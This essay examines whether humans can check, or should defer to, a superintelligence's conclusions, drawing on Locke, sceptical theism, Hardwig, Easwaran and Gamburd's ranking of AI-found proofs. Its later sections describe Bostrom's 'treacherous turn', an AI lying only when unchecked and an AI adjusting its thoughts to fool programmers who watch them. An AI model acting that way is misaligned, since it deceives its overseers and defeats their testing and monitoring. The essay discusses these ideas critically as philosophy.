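# Whether Humans Can Check the Conclusions of a Superhuman Intelligence, and Whether a Conclusion Beyond Our Understanding Has Authority

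## Superhuman reasoning, checking and understanding

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost all domains of interest. It might reach conclusions for reasons no human could follow. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone could check such a conclusion and whether it would deserve belief before someone had explained it. Some also ask whether being beyond human understanding should count in a conclusion's favour.

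Chess players already face a small version of the problem, although a chess engine is not a superintelligence, since chess is a single domain. The strongest engines often choose moves that grandmasters cannot fully explain. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that players trust these moves anyway because the engines are plainly better than they are. That trust comes easily in chess because every game ends in a result that anyone can read, but most questions have no such clear result.

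### Three forms of superintelligence

In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998). He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and they do badly at many things a single brain does well, such as holding a conversation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) later divided the idea into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out side by side.

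A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a million times human speed, it would fit more than two thousand years of thought into one day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. It does best on problems that can be split into parts and worked on separately. Today's research community falls short of this standard, though a vastly larger and better organised one might meet it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whatever its speed at the tasks they can do. Bostrom illustrates this form with animals such as the elephant, which has a large brain but would not learn algebra if given more time or joined by more elephants.

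Much of the later dispute is about whether the quality form can exist. Speed and numbers produce long chains of reasoning, but a human could in principle follow any single step. Only a difference in quality would produce ideas that no human could grasp, even with unlimited time. The theory of computation gives one reason to doubt that such a difference is possible. A person with paper, pencil and unlimited patience could carry out every step that a digital computer performs, so a quality superintelligence running on a computer seems to be just a speed superintelligence. The usual answer is that a person can carry out the steps without understanding what they amount to, as a clerk could do all of a chess engine's arithmetic by hand and still not know why the engine moved its bishop.

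### Truth, checking, understanding and acceptance

You can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a minute by multiplying. Finding the two primes when given only 8,051 takes longer, and the difference in difficulty grows enormously as the numbers get larger. RSA encryption, which secures many online systems, depends on this difference. The public key is the product of two large secret primes, and recovering the primes from the product is exceptionally hard, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026).

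The same thing has happened with numbers that no one could factor by hand. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number. He had found them on 19 September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Newsroom America reports that the advance came from coordinating a great deal of computing capacity, not from a new algorithm. A reader can begin the check with a pencil. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the 270-digit number should end in 391, and it does. Some wrong pairs would also pass that test, so a proper check multiplies all the digits, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

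Four things that people often run together come apart here.

The first is truth, which does not depend on who holds a conclusion or on whether anyone can tell that it is true. The 270-digit number had those factors before anyone looked for them. RSA-2048, a challenge number of 617 digits, also has two prime factors, though nobody had published them by 1 December 2026. On that date, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed the public record as 896 bits, the size of the number Weis factored.

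Checking is any procedure that gives a person good grounds to accept or reject a conclusion, whether or not it shows why the conclusion is true. The factors on the slip are what computer scientists call a certificate, evidence attached to an answer that makes the answer easy to check. With a certificate, you don't need to trust the stranger, know his method or be nearly as clever as he is. But you learn only what the check covers. Multiplying the two numbers shows that they divide the third, but not that both are prime, which takes a separate test, or that the stranger can factor the next number.

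Understanding means grasping why a conclusion is true, well enough to explain it and to use its ideas elsewhere. Factoring is a slightly awkward example of checking without understanding, because there is so little to understand. Multiplying the factors gives you more or less the whole reason why the answer is right, but no idea that would help you factor another number. The gap between checking and understanding is far wider for a long proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, by running it through checking programs. In medicine, clinical trials gave doctors grounds to prescribe the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken, but Carter points out that researchers still do not fully understand how it works.

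Finally, you may accept a conclusion on someone's word, without having their grounds for it. Philosophers call this testimony. If the stranger says he has factored the number but keeps the slip in his pocket, and you believe him, your belief rests on what you know about him. Testimony and checking overlap, because in practice you trust a computer to multiply two 135-digit numbers. But the computer is much easier to trust than the stranger, because you can run the multiplication again on a different machine, with software by a different author who has no stake in the stranger's reputation.

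### How much people already take on trust

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nearly everyone's beliefs depend on testimony, even though it may seem a poor substitute for checking. He used his own beliefs as examples. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular kind. He had no evidence for any of these beliefs, but he had reason to think that someone else did.

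In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B's position can be weak in four ways. B has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence. B may lack the competence to do it, and perhaps could never acquire it. B may be unable to judge whether A's evidence is good. B may not even understand the evidence or how it bears on the conclusion. Hardwig, who had failed to master first-year calculus, said he was in this position on relativity. He still held that B's belief can be rational. Otherwise, he thought, we would have to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more, since each of them can verify a smaller share of what it knows.

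In most of their work, experts depend on other people's expertise, as laypeople do. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then searched millions of photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its share. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what he knows, or the community knows it and no single member does. The second description keeps the traditional link between knowledge and understanding, but it implies that the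 knower is sometimes not a person.

This answers one easy objection to believing a superintelligence, that a rational person never believes what he cannot follow. It does less to show that a superintelligence would deserve belief. Hardwig himself insisted that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and that a person who defers to an expert needs good reasons to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. He also allowed the layperson to refuse an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He thought such faults matter less among experts, because colleagues can test one another's arguments and will expose the culprit. A mind far above every human would have no human colleagues to expose it, and laypeople could no longer check one expert by asking another, unless other machines could fill that role.

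### Opacity, and three senses of "cannot be understood"

A process is opaque to a person who cannot survey or follow its steps. The philosophical literature on opacity starts largely from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which discusses simulations that involve too many calculations for anyone to go through. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) adds that opacity depends in practice on whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to make it. A process can therefore be opaque to a minister who must decide this week but not to her advisers if they have months to study it.

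An answer can be easy to judge even when the process that produced it is opaque. Even if the stranger's method of factoring is entirely hidden, we can check the factors by multiplying them. Conversely, engineers might one day trace everything that goes on inside an AI system and still not understand the theory it produces. Carter separates these problems because either can occur without the other, and worries mainly about theories we can't understand.

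Philosophers disagree about whether opacity comes from the process or from the person looking at it. Alvarado (2021) observes in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that the usual accounts attribute it to the person, who either lacks the technical skill or, being human, cannot access the relevant steps. Alvarado replies that some opacity, particularly in simulations and machine learning, does not arise from such limitations. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* takes up Humphreys's distinction between ordinary and essential opacity and argues that opacity comes in degrees. Here it is enough to separate three things that people may mean when they say that nobody can understand a conclusion.

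They may mean that a particular person cannot understand the conclusion now. Hardwig could not read the mathematics of relativity, though plenty of other people could. Teaching sometimes solves this problem, and when it doesn't, the person can usually ask someone who does understand.

A stronger claim is that no human could understand the reasoning in a lifetime. The physics experiment Hardwig describes took well over a hundred person-years, so no one person could have gone through all of it, though each part was within someone on the team's competence. A superintelligence that was merely fast could produce a great deal of such reasoning. People can divide the work of understanding it, or look for a shorter route to the same result.

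The strongest claim is that no human mind could understand the conclusion, even with unlimited time, teaching and help. If that is ever true, a shorter argument won't help either.

Writers often use evidence for one of the weaker claims to support the strongest. The physicist Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argued that machines may come to use concepts that "may never be understandable to human beings". He was answering Mario Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a human. Schwartz pointed to neural networks trained to identify top quarks, a kind of unstable particle, from their decay products. These networks do significantly better than traditional methods, and better than the handful of simple quantities that physicists extract from them. This is a real finding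 about interpretation, but it fits the second sense at least as well as the third, because the networks' advantage might lie in many small dependencies, each ordinary, that no one can hold in mind together. Schwartz also compared the growth of neural networks with the evolution of brains by counting parameters against synapses. He called this estimate crude, and a count of connections cannot settle whether some ideas are beyond human understanding.

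### Five positions

The main views about conclusions beyond human understanding can be put in a sentence each.

- The fact that a conclusion is beyond us gives it no authority, since nonsense can be just as hard to follow.
- A conclusion has a claim on human belief only if it comes with transmissible reasons, that is, grounds which one person can hand to another, who can then judge them without trusting the giver.
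- Humans should defer to a mind that reasons better than they do, a view that Bostrom has stated as a principle of epistemic deference.
- Nothing that anyone can explain lies beyond human understanding in principle, however long a particular explanation may take.
- A person can check a conclusion, and so have good grounds to accept it, without understanding why it is true.

Several of these positions are compatible. Someone who accepts the stranger's factors because they multiply correctly can agree that checking does not need understanding, and also that the mystery of the stranger's method gave his answer no extra authority. A person may defer to a superintelligence because of its record and give it no credit for being obscure. And the belief that humans could in principle understand everything does not help a patient who has to decide about an operation this afternoon. The sharpest conflict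 is between deference and the demand for transmissible reasons, and it arises when a conclusion comes with no explanation that a human can follow and no check that a human can run.

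## The argument that being beyond understanding confers no authority

The argument that a conclusion gains no authority from being beyond our understanding has four steps. When nobody can explain or check a conclusion, its obscurity may be what people notice most, and they are apt to mistake obscurity for depth. Because a superintelligence would reach conclusions beyond us, a conclusion that is beyond us can seem to deserve the respect we would give a superior mind.

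1. Deep truths, honest mistakes, deliberate deceptions and plain nonsense can all look unintelligible to us.
2. So the fact that we find a conclusion unintelligible does not, by itself, favour its being true.
3. A conclusion has a claim on our belief only so far as something does favour its being true.
4. So whatever authority an unintelligible conclusion has must come from something else, which we can assess.

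Authority here means epistemic authority, not a right to give commands. A source has it in some domain if its word is good reason for belief because it is better placed to be right. We might be able to assess the source's past record, its motives, or a certificate such as the stranger's two factors.

It would be the opposite fallacy to infer that a conclusion is false because it is unintelligible. If deep truth and nonsense look the same to us, we can't conclude from our bafflement that we are looking at nonsense. For example, the English philosopher John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) that before the discovery of algebra, people were amazed by some of the ancient mathematicians' proofs and could hardly help thinking that finding them was "something more than human". The proofs were the work of human beings, and readers who found them baffling had no reason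 to reject them.

### How much obscurity counts as evidence

The first step of the argument is slightly hasty, because a symptom that two conditions share can still help to tell them apart. Colds and flu can both cause a fever, but flu does so far more often, so a fever is evidence of flu. Similarly, truths and falsehoods can both be opaque, but opacity might still be evidence of one or the other, depending on how often each is opaque.

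Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(opaque | true) / P(opaque | false)

The prior odds are the odds that the conclusion is true before you take its opacity into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(opaque | true) is the share of true conclusions that are opaque, and P(opaque | false) is the share of false ones that are. If the two shares are equal, their ratio is 1 and opacity does not change the odds.

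Suppose a source is right half the time, and that 60% of its true conclusions and 80% of its false ones are opaque to us. These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 0.6/0.8 gives posterior odds of 0.75 to 1, so an opaque conclusion has a probability of about 0.43 of being true. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 conclusions, 300 of the 500 true ones and 400 of the 500 false ones are opaque, so 300 of the 700 opaque conclusions, or 43%, are true. Of the 300 we can follow, 200, or 67%, are true.

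False conclusions may be opaque more often than true ones, for two reasons. People catch and reject many of the mistakes they can follow, so the mistakes that survive are mostly ones nobody could follow. A deceiver also has a motive to be obscure, whereas an honest source that wants to be believed has a motive to explain itself when it can.

Obscurity can occasionally add to a conclusion's authority, but only in light of other facts that we can assess. Suppose no grandmaster can explain a certain chess move, and you know that either a grandmaster or a top engine played it. The obscurity suggests that the engine played it, and engines play better, so you have some reason to think the move is good. If a beginner might also have played it, that reason weakens or disappears, because beginners make inexplicable moves all the time. Similarly, if mathematicians have worked on a problem for a century,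 they would probably have found a short, easy solution by now, so a one-page proof may well be more suspect than one that takes experts years to absorb. Obscurity counts as evidence in these cases only because we know who might have played the move or how hard people have already looked for a proof.

Even when our failure to understand a conclusion is evidence against it, that evidence usually matters less than how reliable the source is. If a source is right 90% of the time, and we can't understand 60% of its true conclusions and 80% of its false ones, then a conclusion we can't understand still has about an 87% chance of being true. That is only slightly below 90%, because almost all of our confidence comes from the source's record.

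### Locke on revelation

Religious thinkers have dealt with a version of this problem for centuries. Many believers hold that some truths come from a mind far greater than ours and that humans could never have found them unaided. Locke agreed, but he did not think a proposition gained any authority from being beyond our understanding. He held this even though he thought it probable that several ranks of intelligent beings exist above humans, rising by small steps, much as other animals range below us.

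Locke sorted propositions into three kinds. A proposition is according to reason if we can find it true or probable by examining our ideas and drawing inferences from them, and he put the existence of one God in this class. It is contrary to reason if it conflicts with our clear and distinct ideas, as he thought the existence of more than one God did. It is above reason if we cannot derive its truth or probability in this way, and his example was the resurrection of the dead.

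If a proposition is above reason, reason has left the matter open and a revelation could settle it, but this is not evidence that the proposition is true. Locke thought genuine revelation should override opinions that are only probable, because God can neither deceive nor be deceived. But reason has to judge whether the revelation is genuine and what its words mean, and we should believe the message no more firmly than we have grounds to think that God sent it. If you think it 70% likely that a text comes from God, you can't become 99% sure of something just because you read it there.

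Locke held that no revelation could overturn what we clearly know. To accept a revelation that one body is in two distant places at once, you would have to be surer that God had revealed this, and that you had understood him, than you are that it is impossible. Locke thought nobody could be. But his rule is only as reliable as our sense of what is self-evident, which has sometimes been wrong. It once seemed obvious that two events either happen at the same time or do not, whoever is watching, and relativity showed otherwise. A superintelligence might well correct us on such points. Locke's comparison would still apply, but we should be slower than he was to assume that what seems self-evident to us is more certain.

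Locke complained that every sect gladly uses reason as far as it helps, then cries out that the matter is "above reason". Its opponents can do the same. In a chapter added to later editions of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he discussed people who were certain that God had spoken to them privately. They believed a thing because it was a revelation, and thought it was a revelation because they believed it so firmly. Locke objected that "crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight", since zealots on opposite sides are equally firm in their beliefs.

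Locke then argued that even if a man could tell that an idea had not come to him naturally, it wouldn't follow that the idea came from God, since other spirits might have put it there, and Satan can pass for an angel of light. Likewise, evidence that a message came from a superhuman mind is not yet evidence that the mind is truthful.

Locke pointed out that the prophets themselves had asked for evidence that their messages came from God. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed and heard a voice from it, but he didn't think this authorised him to go to Pharaoh until God had also turned his rod into a serpent. Gideon wanted a sign even after an angel had sent him. These signs were evidence about who had sent the messages, though they didn't explain the messages themselves. Locke even thought that a well-attested miracle could be more convincing the further it departed from ordinary experience,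 which is another case of strangeness counting in its favour. But witnesses can see a burning bush and report it even if they can't explain it.

Locke wanted reasons to trust the source of a revelation, but did not insist on an explanation of what it revealed. His best-known line on the subject, "Reason must be our last judge and guide in everything", might suggest a stricter view, but he added at once that he did not mean we should reject a revelation whenever we cannot derive it from natural principles. Other Enlightenment writers would ask for reasons that everyone could share.

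### Sceptical theism

Locke assumed that God does not lie. A dispute among recent philosophers of religion has cast doubt on that assumption. It grew out of the problem of evil, the question of how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering. William Rowe's well-known example is a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Nobody can think of a greater good that required its suffering, and Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains that philosophers call inferring that there is no reason because we see none a "noseeum" inference, after an insect that bites but is usually too small to see.

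Sceptical theists reject the inference. Stephen Wykstra, who revived the idea in a 1984 paper, argued that failing to see something is good evidence of its absence only if you would probably have seen it had it been there. In one example, a doctor drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and says it is free of bacteria. The doctor can't tell by looking, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Wykstra, as quoted in *Evidential Arguments from Evil*, says Rowe needs grounds for thinking that a good which justified the fawn's suffering would be "seeable". Wykstra thought we should expect not to see such a good, since we stand to God roughly as a baby stands to its parents, and a baby can't judge its parents' plans.

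Michael Bergmann stated the position more carefully. He held that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, or the logical connections between them, are representative of all there are. This doesn't give us good reason to think they are unrepresentative, because we can't tell either way. A chess novice watching a grandmaster is in a similar position. He knows the grandmaster is trying to win, but he may have no idea how a particular move helps.

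Suppose that if God had a reason for allowing the fawn to suffer, there would be a 95% chance of our not seeing it. If there is no reason, we are certain not to see one. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and who sees no reason, should move from 50% to about 51% confidence that there is none. Not seeing a reason is therefore slight evidence that none exists, but far too little to justify believing it.

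The same test applies to a person who reads through a superintelligence's long argument and finds no mistake. This is good evidence that the argument is sound only if the reader would probably have noticed one. Otherwise, it is no better evidence than the doctor's look at the needle.

If sceptical theism succeeds, it removes an objection to belief in God, but it does not show that God exists or that he had a reason for letting the fawn burn. An atheist can accept all of Bergmann's claims. Likewise, saying that a machine may have reasons we can't grasp answers the objection that its conclusion is false merely because it is strange, but does not give anyone a reason to believe the conclusion.

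### Could God have reasons to lie?

In *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, Wielenberg (2010) used the sceptical theists' own reasoning against them. If goods beyond our understanding might justify God in allowing a child to die in agony, such goods might also justify him in telling us something false. We can't think of a reason for God to lie to us, but on the sceptical theists' view that is very little evidence that he has none. So we cannot rule out that what we take for a revelation is a lie told for a good purpose. Wielenberg argued that sceptical theists could either accept that their view leads to scepticism about God's word or give up their reply to the problem of evil.

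The threat is greatest where we have no other evidence. A similar argument suggests that God might be deceiving us about the age of the earth, but a believer can answer that we have ways of learning about the physical world that do not depend on God's telling us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this answer is less plausible for belief in a blissful afterlife in union with God, since many traditions hold that we know of it only because God has told us. If we could not check a superintelligence's conclusion, we would likewise have only its word for it.

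Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson replied that, other things being equal, God would tell us only what is true. They said sceptical theism rules out only judgements about what God would do all things considered. The Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013) quotes the reply and objects that it is "inconsistent and partisan" to doubt our grasp of God's reasons for allowing evil but trust our grasp of his reasons for lying.

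It is also hard to see how their reply helps a believer who wants to rely on a particular revelation. He needs to know whether, all things considered, God told the truth on this occasion, and they give up judgements of that kind.

Segal's *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) argues instead that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own argument against the noseeum inference, so a person may accept theirs and reject his. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* examines both replies and adds two new arguments on Wielenberg's side. The debate is still open, but it has exposed a difficulty for anyone who defends a source by stressing how far its reasons exceed ours. According to The Secular Frontier's *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014), sceptical theists hold that we can't reasonably give any probability, high, low or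 middling, to the claim that God has no justifying reason for some evil. If we are equally unable to give a probability to his having a reason to lie, then stressing the gap between his mind and ours protects his conduct from criticism but leaves us unable to say how much his word should count for.

### What Danaher compared

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) brought sceptical theism into the discussion of superintelligence by comparing it with one step in Bostrom's argument that AI could destroy humanity. The paper was not about whether we should defer to a machine's conclusions.

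Bostrom's critics had proposed keeping a new AI in a closed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that an AI with hostile aims might behave well because it was being tested, and show its real aims only once it was too strong to stop. He called this the treacherous turn. Danaher pointed out that Bostrom and the sceptical theists both reject an inference from how things seem to how they are, by appealing to a superior mind whose plans we may not grasp. Sceptical theists deny that we can conclude suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so, just as Bostrom denies that we can conclude a machine is benign from its seemingly benign behaviour.

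Danaher acknowledged that the cases differ. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, whereas a superhuman AI would only be far more so than we are. God is also supposed to have made everything, so the whole world is some evidence of his character, whereas we would see an AI's behaviour only in an artificial setting. Finally, theists are explaining away apparent evil, while those who warn about AI are explaining away apparent good.

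Danaher then drew two opposite lessons. The treacherous turn may be absurd, because it would have us suspect every machine that has so far behaved well. By Bostrom's reasoning, Danaher suggested, IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be biding its time. Or Bostrom may be right to take such possibilities seriously, in which case we should worry even more than he does and stop AI research altogether. Danaher didn't choose between these lessons, because he thought the choice depended on how likely a possibility must be before we let it guide us. He asked the participants to settle that question.

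Bostrom's comparison is about a machine's aims, but it also applies to the machine's conclusions. If good behaviour under test is weak evidence of good aims, then honest answers under test are weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. Bostrom treats the hiddenness of a superior mind's plans as a reason for suspicion, whereas a person who wants to defer to such a mind because its reasons are hidden would have to treat hiddenness as a reason for trust.

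### How far a machine resembles a God

Believers can ask God for a sign, as Gideon did, but they can't repeat the request under controlled conditions, as people can with a machine. Testers can put the same question to the machine in many forms, or to copies that have no contact with one another, and compare the answers. They can also mix in questions whose answers they already know and score the results. A machine's reliability is therefore not inscrutable in the way that God's reasons are for a sceptical theist, at least on questions whose answers humans can check.

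A superintelligence's honesty is harder to establish. Locke could rely on God's truthfulness because it was part of his idea of God, though Wielenberg is not satisfied even with that. The idea of a superintelligence includes no such guarantee. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Danaher had some sympathy for the contrary view that a more intelligent being would be more likely to discover moral truths, if there are any, and to act on them. But he offered this only as a possibility, and nobody could safely assume it of a particular machine.

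Random tests can detect dishonesty if a machine spreads its lies evenly across its answers. Suppose it lies in one answer out of twenty, and examiners who can recognise a lie check a hundred answers at random. The chance that they catch nothing is about 0.6%, so a clean result would be strong evidence against lying at that rate. But if the machine lies only when it can tell that nobody is able to check, the examiners will get a clean result every time. Comparing copies of the machine does not solve this problem, since they share its aims and blind spots. Looking inside the machine, which we could not do with a God, might solve it, but Bostrom warned that a sufficiently clever AI could realise that its programmers were watching its thoughts and adjust them.

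## The view that reasons must be transmissible to humans

The argument from obscurity still lets a superintelligence earn belief easily, because if its past answers have been right, its next one is probably right too, whether or not anyone can follow it. A stricter view holds that a conclusion has no full claim on our belief until someone can give us the reasons for it and we can judge them for ourselves. A good record may be reason enough to act, as a patient acts on a doctor's advice, but it leaves us dependent on the source for as long as we hold the belief. If we learn a proof from a man who turns out to be a liar, we can keep it because we can check it ourselves, whereas we would have to give up a fact we accepted on his word or find other evidence for it.

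### Kant and Popper on authority

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment as people's emergence from an immaturity they have brought on themselves. Its motto was "have the courage to use your own understanding". Kant mocked the comfort of having guardians. He wrote that he need not trouble himself at all if he had a book to understand for him, a pastor to have a conscience for him and a physician to judge his diet. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Gamburd adds a fourth guardian, "a machine that proves for me".

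Kant criticized people who could think for themselves but didn't, and he called their immaturity self-incurred because they lacked courage, not understanding. His criticism fits a mathematician who could read a machine's proof but won't make the effort. It does not obviously fit one who could study the proof for a lifetime and still fail to follow it. But Kant also thought that dependence becomes almost second nature, so that people who have long relied on guardians find it hard to manage without them. This would be a drawback of relying even on a guardian who was always right.

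The philosopher of science Karl Popper denied that any source of knowledge has authority. In his lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* (1960), he said that philosophers had been wrong to ask whether we should trust the senses or the intellect, since every source sometimes misleads us. He wanted to ask instead how we can find and remove our errors. By his standard, a superintelligence's conclusion is one more conjecture, which we should welcome and then try to refute.

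Popper supports the demand for transmissible reasons less than he may seem to. He thought people should be able to criticise a conclusion, but not that it needed supporting grounds, so he could accept a prediction from a machine that nobody understands if the prediction survived severe tests. He also thought we get most of our knowledge from tradition, by being told things and reading them. His view does rule out accepting a conclusion on trust when there is nothing to test.

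### Easwaran's condition on proofs

Mathematicians come closest to meeting this demand in practice. One example is the proof that there is no largest prime number, which goes back to Euclid. For any whole number N, if you multiply together all the numbers from 1 to N and add 1, dividing the result by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1. Any prime that divides the result must therefore be larger than N. You can check the proof without knowing who wrote it.

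In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Easwaran calls a proof transferable if an expert who considers each step will come to believe the conclusion from the text alone, regardless of how the author arrived at the steps. The proof may skip steps, as published proofs usually do, if competent readers can fill the gaps. Easwaran was trying to explain why mathematicians accept very long proofs that probably contain mistakes, yet reject "probabilistic proofs" that are far less likely to be wrong.

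His main example is the Miller–Rabin test, a fast way to find out whether a large number is prime. Each round of the test picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. If the large number is prime, the calculation never raises an alarm. If it is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers would raise one. The chance that a number which is not prime gets through k rounds is therefore small:

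P(passes k rounds | not prime) ≤ 1/4^k

After fifteen rounds the limit is below one in a billion. Someone who started with odds of a thousand to one against the number being prime should now put them at about a million to one in favor.

Readers of the result are worse off than the person who ran the test. For example, 91 is not prime, since it is 7 × 13, but the test fails to reveal this when it uses any of 18 of the 90 smaller numbers. An author who wanted to pass 91 off as prime could report that she had tried 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22. All her calculations would be correct, and readers who repeated them would get the same results. If she had picked six numbers at random, 91 would have had about one chance in 16,000 of passing the test. But readers can't tell from the six numbers how she chose them, so they have to take her word for it.

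Easwaran considered fixing the list of trial numbers in advance, for instance by taking them from the digits of π. But an author who can choose which large number to test could then search for one that happens to pass every trial on the list. Readers could also rerun the test with their own random numbers, but Easwaran held that they would then have a different proof, not the author's. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objected to the definition and argued that these arguments do transfer under any suitable definition. The objection is fair, because a reader who reruns the test no longer depends on the author's honesty, which was the point of asking for a transferable proof.

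Transferability does not make a proof more certain. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of modern algebra, takes up about 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians. No one person has followed all of it, and it almost certainly contains some invalid steps, so fifteen rounds of the prime test are arguably more likely to give a correct result. Easwaran thought transferability benefits the community. If every argument is public in a form that experts can go through, nobody needs special authority, and people can find old mistakes when standards of rigour rise. Easwaran was answering earlier papers by Fallis, who conceded in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that he had considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians.

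Easwaran claimed that mathematicians follow this norm, but left open whether they should. He also distinguished transferability from explanation. Many proofs that explain very little are perfectly transferable, as are the two factors of Weis's 270-digit number. Mathematicians who wrote about AI proofs in 2026 often wanted explanation as well, so that a human could see why the conclusion is true.

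### Gamburd's ranking of proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof consisted of 166 pages of prose and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. When Gamburd finished his essay twelve days later, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof.

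Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase by how much of each a human has followed. The bottom step holds proofs that one person can grasp whole. The computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem is higher up, as is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. A proof checker verified Hales's proof in 2014. In both cases humans devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. The next step is machine-assisted work on related fluid equations by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster conveyed its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call. The OpenAI proof is a step above that, unread but presumably readable. Gamburd reserves the step above it for proofs too long and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He expects such proofs before long, because developers reward a proving system when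 the checker accepts its proof, whether or not a reader can follow it.

He does not object to machines in themselves. The turning point on his staircase comes "where the understanding leaves". He borrows a distinction from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that to understand a theory you must know why to take a certain route, as well as that nothing blocks it. A formal check shows only that nothing blocks the route.

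Gamburd thinks this matters well beyond mathematics. Enlightenment thinkers wanted knowledge that did not depend on authority and was the same for a peasant and a prince, and mathematics showed them that such knowledge existed. He calls a statement "revealed" when people cannot understand it but believe it because some person or procedure has certified it as true. Thomas Aquinas's articles of faith were revealed in this sense. If mathematicians publish such statements, award prizes for them and build on them, Gamburd says, then the field that showed knowledge could be independent of authority will itself contain articles of faith. He wants mathematicians to count a result as mathematics only when at least one person understands why it is true and can explain it to others.

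Gamburd's definition combines not understanding a theorem with taking someone's word for it, but the first doesn't require the second. You can accept a theorem you don't understand without relying on OpenAI's word, because the Lean files are public and anyone can run the checker. Gamburd's own notes mention someone who reported doing so on 17 September. You would still have to trust Lean and trust that the formal statement matches the original problem, but a medieval layman had no comparable check to run. A proof that nobody has read in twelve days is also very different from one that nobody could ever read. Gamburd is clear about this difference, and his case depends mostly on the second kind, which he was predicting.

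### What a formal proof can leave out

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take a similar view of the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They hold that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. A proof contains ideas that experts can grasp, discuss and reuse. It also gives reasons that don't depend on testimony, since in principle you can check it yourself. They admit that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often have to trust colleagues in other fields.

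The appeal to non-testimonial reasons does not obviously exclude formal proofs, because running a checker on your own computer is not much like taking a person's word. Easwaran treated computer proofs as a borderline case, because readers can run the same program and inspect any part of the reasoning. De Toffoli and Duede's argument therefore depends mainly on intelligibility.

Many philosophers say that an informal proof is correct because a corresponding formal proof exists. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) reply that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one only if it tracks the steps of the human argument and adequately represents the theorem.

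Their example of a tracking failure is a mistaken version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose someone multiplies the numbers up to N, adds 1, notes that nothing from 2 to N divides the result, and concludes that the result is prime. That is wrong, because if N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and Lean can prove it, but a formal proof of a theorem doesn't show whether a particular person's argument for it works.

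A failure of representation, where a formal definition doesn't match the intended concept, is worse. An early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, used a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. The proof still succeeded because any statement is true of every member of an empty set. Mathematicians guard against this by testing definitions on many cases, which increases their confidence but gives no deductive guarantee.

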